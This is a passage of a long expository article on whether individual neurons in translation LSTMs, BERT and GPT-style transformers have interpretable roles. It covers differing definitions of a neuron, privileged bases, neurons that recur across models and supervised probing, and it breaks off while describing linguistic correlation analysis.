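# Do individual neurons have interpretable roles? Evidence from neural machine translation, BERT and transformer circuits research

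## What "neuron" means in translation models, BERT and GPT

A language model represents each word it reads as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers to compute its output. Researchers call a single number in such a vector a neuron. The vectors as a whole clearly carry information about grammar and meaning, but it is much less clear whether a single neuron has a role that a person could describe. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to find out by plotting, ranking, deleting and adjusting neurons one at a time.

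In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained an English-to-Spanish model on United Nations documents. The model represents each English word by 500 numbers, and each number is a neuron. They fitted a simple statistical model to guess, from one neuron's value alone, whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. Neuron 232 gave the best guesses, with an F1 score of about 0.6, while the next best neuron in the same network scored 0.3. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.) The identity of the current word explains only 31% of the variation in neuron 232's value, so the neuron does more than detect the bracket characters themselves. However, a score of 0.6 means that many guesses were wrong, and the neuron may also respond to other properties.

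A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as being inside parentheses. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Researchers often look for these responses by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. They also use ablation, replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its mean or a value from another input to see what changes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, while ablation gives evidence about whether the model uses it.

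Studies of translation models, BERT and GPT-style models each apply the word "neuron" to a different vector.

### Units in recurrent translation models

Neuron 232 belongs to a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. At step $t$ it holds two vectors of equal length, a memory cell $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$. From the current input and the previous hidden state it computes an input gate $i$, a forget gate $f$ and an output gate $o$, all with entries between 0 and 1, and a vector $g$ of candidate values between −1 and 1. Then it updates:

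$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so entry 232 of the memory keeps some fraction of its old value, adds some fraction of a new one, and passes through the output gate to give entry 232 of the hidden state. The other entries can influence it only through the gates and the candidate values.

A translation system of this type has an encoder and a decoder, each a stack of LSTM layers. The encoder processes the source sentence and produces a hidden state for each word. The decoder generates the translation word by word. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives it a weighted average of the encoder's hidden states, with most of the weight on the source words that matter for the next output word. Bau and colleagues used two layers of 500 dimensions, and their neurons are the 500 entries of the encoder's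 top-layer hidden state.

In an earlier study of LSTMs, *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of single memory cells. One cell in effect counted line length, starting high on each line and decaying until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the parentheses after an "if". One quotation cell held its state for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. These examples were hand-picked, and coloured text doesn't show how many cells follow such clear patterns or what the network does with them. *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) traced the length of a translation system's output to a collection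 of hidden units.

The best-known precursor is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked the reviewer's sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the unit at 1 or −1 during generation, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews, though some of the unfavourable ones still contained a cheerful sentence. The result is remarkably clean, but the setting favours it, because a running estimate of sentiment helps to predict nearly everything in a corpus of only product reviews.

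### Hidden-state dimensions in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, a design that processes all the words of a text in parallel. It first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, this vector has 768 entries, and twelve blocks revise it in turn. In each block, attention brings information from all the other positions, on both sides, into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After each step, the block adds the result to that step's input and rescales the sum. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words and whether one sentence followed another.

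In a footnote in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) define a neuron as one dimension of a representation, "even when the representation is the output of a complex operation". In BERT, the representation is the output of a whole block. BERT therefore has 9,984 neurons, which Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* by multiplying 13 layers, including the embeddings, by 768 dimensions.

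Such a broad definition is practical because every network produces vectors, whatever its internal machinery. Durrani and colleagues could therefore run the same test on three transformers and ELMo, a recurrent model with 3,072 neurons by this count. But the definition ignores how the network computed each value. A second footnote confusingly uses "features" and "neurons" interchangeably, which takes for granted that a neuron corresponds to a feature.

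### MLP neurons in GPT-style models

Circuits research, which tries to work out a network's algorithms from its components and the weights between them, grew out of the study of image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) takes as its main example InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The essay proposes that features correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, which may or may not coincide with a single neuron. After thousands of hours of inspection, the team held that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, some other direction) is understandable, and they offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves.

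*Zoom In* also reports a "polysemantic" neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In another part of the network, a neuron detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Circuits researchers therefore already half-suspected that the neuron was the wrong unit when they began studying language models. Their work had some connection to the earlier work on text, since *Zoom In* cites Karpathy and colleagues.

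The language models in question are mostly transformers of the GPT type, which predict the next token and let each position attend only to itself and earlier ones. Circuits researchers describe them in terms of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. An attention layer reads the stream, fetches information from earlier tokens and adds the result. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), reads the stream and adds

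$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Here $W_{in}$ maps the stream to a longer vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2), and converts the scores to probabilities.

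In this tradition a neuron is one entry of the long vector in the middle, read after $\sigma$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, uses this definition. One row of $W_{in}$ determines which inputs activate an MLP neuron, and one column of $W_{out}$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to its activation. GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers, 36,864 in all. BERT-base also has 36,864, inside its feed-forward networks, and none of them is among the 9,984.

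Papers that define "neuron" differently sometimes share an author. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the translation study, both BERT studies, and the paper by Stolfo and colleagues, where "neuron" means an MLP neuron. He also co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which describes neurons as polysemantic and hard to interpret and builds its circuits from other units. Those units come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a small transformer. D. Anthony Bau, who co-wrote the translation study, is not the David Bau who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The translation study cites David Bau's earlier research on vision networks.

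### Which of these vectors has a privileged basis

Many sets of axes can describe the same vector. Sometimes the architecture distinguishes one set, usually by applying a nonlinearity to each axis separately, and those axes form a privileged basis. The axes are arbitrary if we could rotate the vector and adjust all the weights that write or read it so that the network still computes exactly the same function.

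MLP neurons have a privileged basis. The nonlinearity gives different results along different axes, so rotating its inputs changes the computation in a way that adjusting the surrounding linear weights cannot, in general, undo. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1), and $\sigma$ is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying $\sigma$ directly gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which $\sigma$ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

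An LSTM also operates on individual coordinates. Its gates multiply each coordinate separately, and so does the step from memory to hidden state, so a rotation would mix values that the network stores and releases individually. The numbering of the units is still arbitrary. Shuffling an LSTM's units along with their weights doesn't change what it computes, which is why the best parentheses neuron is number 232 in one of Bau and colleagues' English–Spanish models and number 208 in another.

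The residual stream, by contrast, has nothing comparable to a gate or an activation function in either BERT or GPT. Every layer writes to it and reads from it through a matrix. If $R$ is a rotation, replacing each writing matrix $W_{out}$ with $RW_{out}$ and each reading matrix $W_{in}$ with $W_{in}R^{\top}$ changes the stream from $x$ to $Rx$. Each layer still receives the same input, since $W_{in}R^{\top}Rx = W_{in}x$. LayerNorm, the common form of normalisation, weakens this argument slightly because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each one its own learned scale. The argument holds slightly less well for BERT than for GPT because BERT applies those scales to the layer output itself.

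| Model | What counts as a neuron | Number | Operation on each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM translator (Bau and colleagues) | Entry of the encoder's top hidden state | 500 | Gates and tanh |
| BERT-base (Durrani and colleagues; Dalvi and colleagues) | Entry of a layer's output | 768 in each of 13 layers | None by design, apart from LayerNorm's scales |
| GPT-2 Small (Stolfo and colleagues) | Entry of the MLP's middle vector | 3,072 in each of 12 layers | Activation function |

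### Why trained models favour some axes anyway

A few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values, although by this reasoning none should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. They found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 dimensions at some point took values far outside the normal range. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors at random, so the standard axes differed from random ones.

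Elhage and colleagues ruled out two possible causes of the heavy tails. The tails remained under a simplified normalisation that treats all axes alike. Limited arithmetic precision was not the cause either, since models performed just as well when forced to pass information between layers in randomly rotated coordinates. The researchers then suspected Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models, but did not confirm that it was the cause. Adam keeps running statistics of the gradient for each parameter and scales that parameter's update accordingly, so its steps depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such dependence.

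Later experiments give strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so it may not have learned enough to develop outliers. Caples and Neuhaus ruled out this explanation in a 12-million-parameter model by training it with each optimiser to the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, and its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) stayed near 0 while Adam's passed 100. Kaul and colleagues also built a variant of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, which removed the outliers without reducing performance. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports a similar reduction with optimisers that adapt their rotation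 during training. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) found that two rotationally equivalent transformers trained with Adam diverge from the first update.

The axes of a trained residual stream are therefore not arbitrary, but the evidence does not show that single dimensions tend to line up with linguistic features, which would have supported the BERT studies. The outliers sit in the same dimensions whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues consider them a by-product of the optimiser that corresponds to no meaningful feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features do align with the outlier dimensions, but give no details. These language-model results also all come from GPT-style networks or close relatives, and a few huge coordinates are compatible with almost any arrangement of the other seven hundred. Researchers would still have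 to test each dimension of BERT to find out whether it tracks verbs, for example.

### What this does to comparisons

Results about hidden-state dimensions do not carry over to MLP neurons. In a GPT-style model, each coordinate of the residual stream is the sum of the embedding's value, the attention layers' contributions so far, and a contribution from each of the 3,072 neurons in every MLP so far. One MLP neuron generally adds to all 768 coordinates at once. Ablating a neuron therefore removes one term from these sums, while ablating a coordinate blocks a channel that every later layer reads. Evidence that a coordinate matters does not show that any single MLP neuron does, or the reverse. The translation studies share methods and authors with the BERT studies, but they are closer to circuits research in this respect because an LSTM unit is at least something the network computes separately.

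Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so dimension 5 of one layer and dimension 5 of the next can share much of their value. They are still counted as two neurons in the figure of 9,984.

The choice of axes matters most for claims about how many neurons a property occupies. If a model represents a property along a single direction unrelated to the axes, each of 768 coordinates will typically be about 1/√768, or 4%, of the direction's length, so the property will look spread across the whole layer when dimensions are studied one at a time. Durrani and colleagues found that 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons are enough to label parts of speech about as well as the full set, which reaches 96% accuracy. If the vectors are rotated, an ordinary linear probe on the full set can still reach 96%, because its weights can be rotated to match, but the number of neurons needed may change.

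## Neurons that recur across separately trained models

If the axes of a vector were arbitrary, two training runs would be unlikely to put the same information on a single axis. A neuron that reappears in independent runs therefore suggests that something about the data or the task favours it. Researchers in both traditions also guessed that recurring neurons matter most and are easiest to understand. If so, they could find interesting neurons without first choosing which linguistic properties to look for.

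The idea of looking for neurons that recur across separately trained models came from vision research. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several image networks and compared their neurons. They first tried to match individual neurons, then to predict each neuron from a few neurons in another network, and finally to match whole groups. The networks learned similar low-dimensional spaces, but the individual neurons spanning those spaces differed.

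### Four ways to rank translation neurons

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on English source sentences: three for each of five target languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish) and three auto-encoders, which only reproduce the English. The three models for a language each learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences. The researchers then ran the models on the same text and computed the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between neurons in different models. If $x_i^m$ stands for the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$, two of their four rankings use these scores:

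$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|, \qquad \mathrm{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\, \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

MaxCorr is the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in the other models. MinCorr takes the strongest correlation in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these. With three models, a neuron whose best matches in the other two are 0.9 and 0.4 has a MaxCorr of 0.9 and a MinCorr of 0.4. A second neuron with best matches of 0.7 and 0.6 would rank below it under MaxCorr but above it under MinCorr. MaxCorr favours properties that emerge strongly in at least two models, while MinCorr favours properties that emerge in all of them. Both use absolute values, which makes sense for an LSTM because flipping a unit's sign, along with the weights that write and read it, leaves the network's output unchanged.

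The third ranking uses linear regression to predict each neuron's activation from all 500 neurons of another model, and puts the neurons with the smallest errors first. A neuron can rank high even if the other model spreads the same information over many neurons.

The fourth, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), first reduces each model's vectors to the principal components that account for 99% of their variance. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, whose activations correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. SVCCA therefore ranks directions, each of which may combine many neurons.

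Only MaxCorr and MinCorr test whether single neurons recur, because rotating either model's vectors would change both scores. Rotating the vectors of the model that supplies the predictors would not change the regression's errors, and rotating either model's vectors would not change the directions SVCCA finds.

All four methods rank neurons, so they would produce a top ten even if no neuron recurred across models, and Bau and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as a real match. They mainly checked the rankings by erasing neurons, which damaged translations far more when they started from the top of a ranking than from the bottom.

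### What the recurring translation neurons encode

Bau and colleagues took the top ten neurons from each ranking in one English–Spanish model and measured how much of the variance in their activation is explained by the word's position in the sentence or by the word itself. The table counts the neurons for which one of these explains more than half the variance.

| Ranking | Mostly position | Mostly word identity | Neither |
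|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA (directions) | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464, which ranks first in both the MaxCorr and regression lists. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few neurons to encode, while a word carries several kinds of linguistic information that the model spreads over many neurons. Recovering that information requires a method that combines neurons rather than matching them one by one. MinCorr is probably further biased towards position because it requires a match in every model, and position is one of the few things that matter equally for translating into Chinese, translating into Spanish and copying English.

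MaxCorr gives the most interesting list for a linguist. Of the four neurons in its "neither" column, three track the boundaries of noun phrases and one activates for several words after "and" or "or", so all four depend on context. Its top 20 also include a plural-noun detector with an F1 of 0.87, the parentheses neuron 232, and a neuron that separates English nouns with feminine Spanish translations ("islands") from those with masculine translations ("states"). The researchers could not label three of the 20. Thirteen of MinCorr's top 20 neurons encode position.

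The parentheses neurons provide some direct evidence of a link between recurrence and interpretability. In 13 of the 15 translation models, MaxCorr ranks the neuron that best detects parentheses in the top 40 of 500. It ranks 119th and 140th in the other two, which are also the only models whose best parentheses neuron has an F1 below 0.4. MaxCorr also identified a neuron that activates on numbers only at the start of a sentence, apparently to detect list items. A researcher using a standard set of grammatical labels would be unlikely to look for such a neuron.

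The best evidence that the training task affects which neurons recur comes from verb tense. One neuron in an English–Arabic model activates positively on present-tense verbs and negatively on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". The closest matches in the three French models have correlations of −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48 with this neuron, and those in the other two Arabic models have correlations of 0.66 and 0.57. In the auto-encoders, which copy English, the correlations are only −0.33, −0.19 and −0.03. Translating into French requires working out tense, but copying English does not. Chinese has no explicit tense marking, and the correlations for its models fall in between, at −0.51, −0.30 and −0.18. However, the groups overlap, since the weakest Chinese and Spanish matches (0.18 and 0.22 in absolute value) are below the best auto-encoder match (0.33), and three models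 per language is a small sample.

Much the same team used a simpler version of MaxCorr in a companion study, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018). For each task, they trained three models on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two models. They did this for language models as well as translation models. Their formula as written has no absolute value, so it would miss a counterpart with the opposite sign, such as the French tense neurons.

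Training several models takes a lot of compute, so Dalvi and colleagues tested whether one model would be enough. They ranked a single model's neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. These rankings shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and ablating neurons in the cross-model order damaged translation the most. The cross-model ranking therefore includes important neurons that these two statistics miss, though both are crude and a better single-model method might match it more closely. Position neurons were again near the top of the cross-model ranking, along with neurons for conjunctions, determiners and punctuation.

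### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Circuits researchers ran a similar experiment on MLP neurons about five years later. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium, and five of GPT-2 Small, that differ only in their random training seed. They cite work by Bau and colleagues and by Li and colleagues as an inspiration for the design, and they list the work of Dalvi and colleagues among earlier findings of linguistic neurons. These citations show that the two research traditions are more closely connected than their different vocabularies suggest.

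The researchers ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated every neuron in model $a$ with every neuron in models $b$ to $e$. With 98,304 candidates in each copy of GPT-2 Medium, a neuron may find a fairly good match by luck, or because many combinations of neurons carry the same information. To correct for this, they multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random Gaussian matrix, which approximately rotates them, and searched again for the best match. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two results:

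$$\mathrm{Excess}(x_i^a) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m \neq a} \Big[ \max_j \rho(x_i^a, x_j^m) - \max_k \rho(x_i^a, z_k^m) \Big]$$

The sum runs over the four other models, $x_j^m$ is a neuron of model $m$, and $z_k^m$ is a coordinate of one of that model's rotated layers. Suppose a neuron's best matches average 0.8. If its matches in the rotated layers average 0.2, the excess is 0.6. If they average 0.5, the excess is 0.3, and much of the apparent agreement does not depend on the neuron axes. Bau and colleagues had no comparable control.

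Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a cutoff they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualify, or about 1.3%. The share is 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a similarly sized model from another family. The models compared in each case share their architecture and training data, which the researchers consider favourable conditions for finding universal neurons. They take the low figures as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

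| | Bau and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Entry of an LSTM encoder's top hidden state | MLP neuron |
| Difference between models | Training sentences and target language | Random seed |
| Candidates in each other model | 500 | 98,304 in GPT-2 Medium |
| Control for chance matches | None | Best match in rotated layers |
| Result | A ranking of all neurons | The share above a cutoff |

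Gurnee and colleagues also compared each neuron's best match in its most similar model with its best match in its least similar one. These scores are MaxCorr and MinCorr, apart from the sign of the correlation. They differ by only 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons, so a neuron that recurs in one copy of GPT-2 usually recurs in all of them. For the translation models, MaxCorr and MinCorr give quite different lists of neurons, probably because those models were trained on different tasks.

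### How universal neurons behave

Universal neurons have a large negative bias, so they are usually off, but they occasionally take very large positive values. This gives their values before the nonlinearity a high skew and kurtosis, whereas those of an ordinary neuron roughly follow a bell curve, with a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, which suggests that they are useful, since training penalised large weights.

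This is how a monosemantic neuron should behave if its feature is rare. However, a neuron that responds to three unrelated rare features would also be off most of the time and strongly on now and then, so the statistics alone do not establish that a neuron is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token is in capitals, contains a digit or is a plural noun. For each test they computed the fraction of the neuron's variance that the answer explains:

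$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the activation, $y$ is 1 for tokens that pass the test and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ is the fraction that pass. Bau and colleagues used the same kind of measure for position and word identity.

Most of the neurons they could identify belong to a few families:

- **Unigram neurons**, the most common, activate on one particular word or word piece and sit mainly in the first two layers. Some respond to a letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Such neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters.
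- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- **Position neurons** depend on how far into the text a token is, and are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.
- **Syntax neurons** respond to negation, plurals or verb forms, and appear throughout the network.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to topics or contexts, such as medical abstracts, text that is not in English, or places in Canada.

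Gurnee and colleagues also sorted universal neurons by their output weights, which reveal how they affect predictions.

Position, particular words and grammar are prominent in both this list and the catalogue from the translation models. The list also shows why recurrence is a poor measure of how interesting a neuron is. A neuron that counts tokens has a clear role, and any model that needs to track position may develop one, but finding one reveals little about how the model handles language.

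There are also more universal neurons than separate roles. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates within a single model, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The weights of these duplicates usually differ. One suggested explanation is that they respond alike to a common feature, but each also responds to its own set of rarer features. The same could be true of neurons matched across two models. Neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, and common inputs can dominate the correlation, so two neurons may pass the test while differing in most of their rarer responses.

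### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same score to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. These figures are slightly higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues compared the reference model with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, roughly doubling at 0.4 and falling to between 2% and 2.4% at 0.6.

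More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lowest in layers 2 to 5. Most universal neurons therefore form early and stay universal, but the study does not show how early, because its first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training.

Nandan and colleagues also set groups of neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions and raised the loss substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect. This fits the guess that recurring neurons matter, but the paper describes the second group as all the non-universal neurons. That would be about 95% of the total, and it is hard to believe that GPT-2 Small works almost normally without them. If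 the group was a smaller control sample, the result is plausible but still hard to interpret. Universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing them should do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare them with non-universal neurons of similar weight in the same layer.

### Larger models and other families

The studies of GPT-2 did not settle whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues raised the possibility because GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share of them than GPT-2 Small, but the low share in Pythia-160M suggests that size is not the whole explanation.

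A much larger comparison shows that the share does fall. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) matched MLP neurons between models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. They kept only the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. They call the neurons in these pairs Rosetta neurons, after earlier work on vision models that also inspired Gurnee and colleagues.

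The number of Rosetta neurons grows as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about a fifth. The trend was similar when a neuron had to match in three families. Untrained networks produced few matches and no consistent trend, so the procedure alone does not create the pattern. However, the counts are not comparable with the 1 to 5% found in GPT-2, because two neurons can be each other's best match even if their correlation is low.

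Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of how a network might allocate its neurons. Features compete for a limited number $N$ of neurons, and the feature of rank $r$ has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature from others. The network then solves

$$\max_{s_r \geq 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \leq \kappa N$$

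where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that purifying an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta} - 1$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$ and zero beyond it. The total isolation used is then roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the budget is $\kappa N$, the cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features clean enough for their neurons to match across models. The remaining features share neurons in mixtures that differ from one network to the next.

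The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2, but this agreement is only weak evidence for the model because nobody has measured $\beta$ independently. The model also predicts that neurons above the cutoff become cleaner as networks grow. In Pythia, the output weights of Rosetta neurons do concentrate on fewer vocabulary items in larger models, while those of other neurons remain unselective. Larger models also have more Rosetta neurons that respond to code and mathematics.

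One of these neurons, in Pythia-6.9B, responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages and reached an F1 of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 for random selection. After further training on the functions selected using the Rosetta neuron, GPT-2 predicted JavaScript almost exactly as well as it did after training on correctly labelled data. A single neuron can evidently be very selective even in a model with billions of parameters, but the researchers chose this example for its selectivity, so it does not show how typical such neurons are.

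### Features that recur without matching neurons

A neuron without a counterpart in other models may still represent something that every model learns. Suppose one model has a neuron for past tense, while another represents it as an equal mixture of 100 neurons. If those 100 neurons vary independently, each correlates with the first model's tense neuron at only 0.1. Any search for matching neurons would miss this relationship, but a regression on all 100 would predict the tense neuron perfectly.

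*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) applied the neuron matching of Bau and colleagues to the hidden-state dimensions of versions of ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet. For each neuron in a layer, the paper took the highest correlation with any neuron in another layer, then averaged these correlations over the layer. The scores were high between layers of the same model and low between different models. Measures that compare whole layers showed considerable similarity across models, and the highest cross-model scores came from using regression to predict single neurons from all the neurons in another model's layer.

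Wu and colleagues saw no major difference when they averaged only the best-matched neurons, which suggests that the overall average was not hiding a small well-matched minority. The models differed in both training data and architecture, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Still, the pattern is expected given the residual stream, because layers of one transformer share a stream and therefore its axes, whereas separate models have no axes in common.

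Recent models give the same result. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of four language models with about a billion parameters each. A typical dimension's best match in another model had a correlation of only 0.14, and leaving out the dimensions with enormous values made no difference. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with one set of units for all four models. When active units were selected separately for each model, a typical unit's activations in two models correlated at 0.79.

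The gap between 0.14 and 0.79 overstates the advantage of directions over neurons, because the shared autoencoder is trained in a way that rewards agreement between models. Separately trained autoencoders are a fairer comparison. Their best-matched units correlate at about 0.44, which is still about three times the figure for raw dimensions, although autoencoders also have more units and so more candidates for a match.

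Even directions within small groups of neurons do not always recur across networks. *Convergent Learning* found shared spaces in vision networks, but *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports that almost no single neurons or small sets of neurons learned similar representations in different networks, whether near the input or the output. Where whole layers near the output were similar, the paper attributes the similarity to the networks' shared task.

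Evidence also suggests that the most stable directions in MLPs are often individual neurons. Transcoders imitate an MLP block using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use them because they expect these units to be easier to interpret than neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders from different random seeds and checked which units appeared in both. With 32,000 units, about 9,800 recurred, and 78% of those had weights that closely matched a single MLP neuron. With a million units, 22,000 recurred, and 48% of those matched a neuron.

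The transcoders in each comparison imitated the same language model, so its neurons gave both transcoders the same fixed reference points. Two separately trained language models would share such reference points only for neurons that recur in both.

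## Ranking neurons with supervised classifiers

Supervised methods start with a property, such as being a verb. A researcher labels the words of a few thousand sentences for that property and searches for the neurons that best predict the labels. Any neuron found this way comes with a candidate description. A neuron that recurs across models may also be worth inspecting, but researchers still have to work out what it responds to. Supervised search, however, covers only properties that someone has thought to label.

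### Linguistic correlation analysis

The main supervised method in the translation and BERT studies is linguistic correlation analysis. Dalvi and colleagues introduced it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* alongside their cross-model ranking. The method has three steps.

The first step is to run the trained model on labelled text and record every neuron's activation for every word. The translation model's encoder has 2,000 neurons (two LSTM layers, each reading the sentence in both directions with 500 units per direction), so word $i$ becomes a list $z_i$ of 2,000 numbers. For part-of-speech tags, the text was 20,000 sentences from the model's training data, labelled by standard tagging programs.

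The second step is to train a logistic regression classifier that predicts the label from these numbers. The classifier has one weight per neuron for each tag $l$, which together form the vector $\theta_l$. It gives word $x_i$ the tag $l$ with probability

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

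The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct tags a low probability. The second adds up the absolute values of all the weights (the L1 penalty), and the third adds up their squares (the L2 penalty). Training updates only the classifier, not the translation model.

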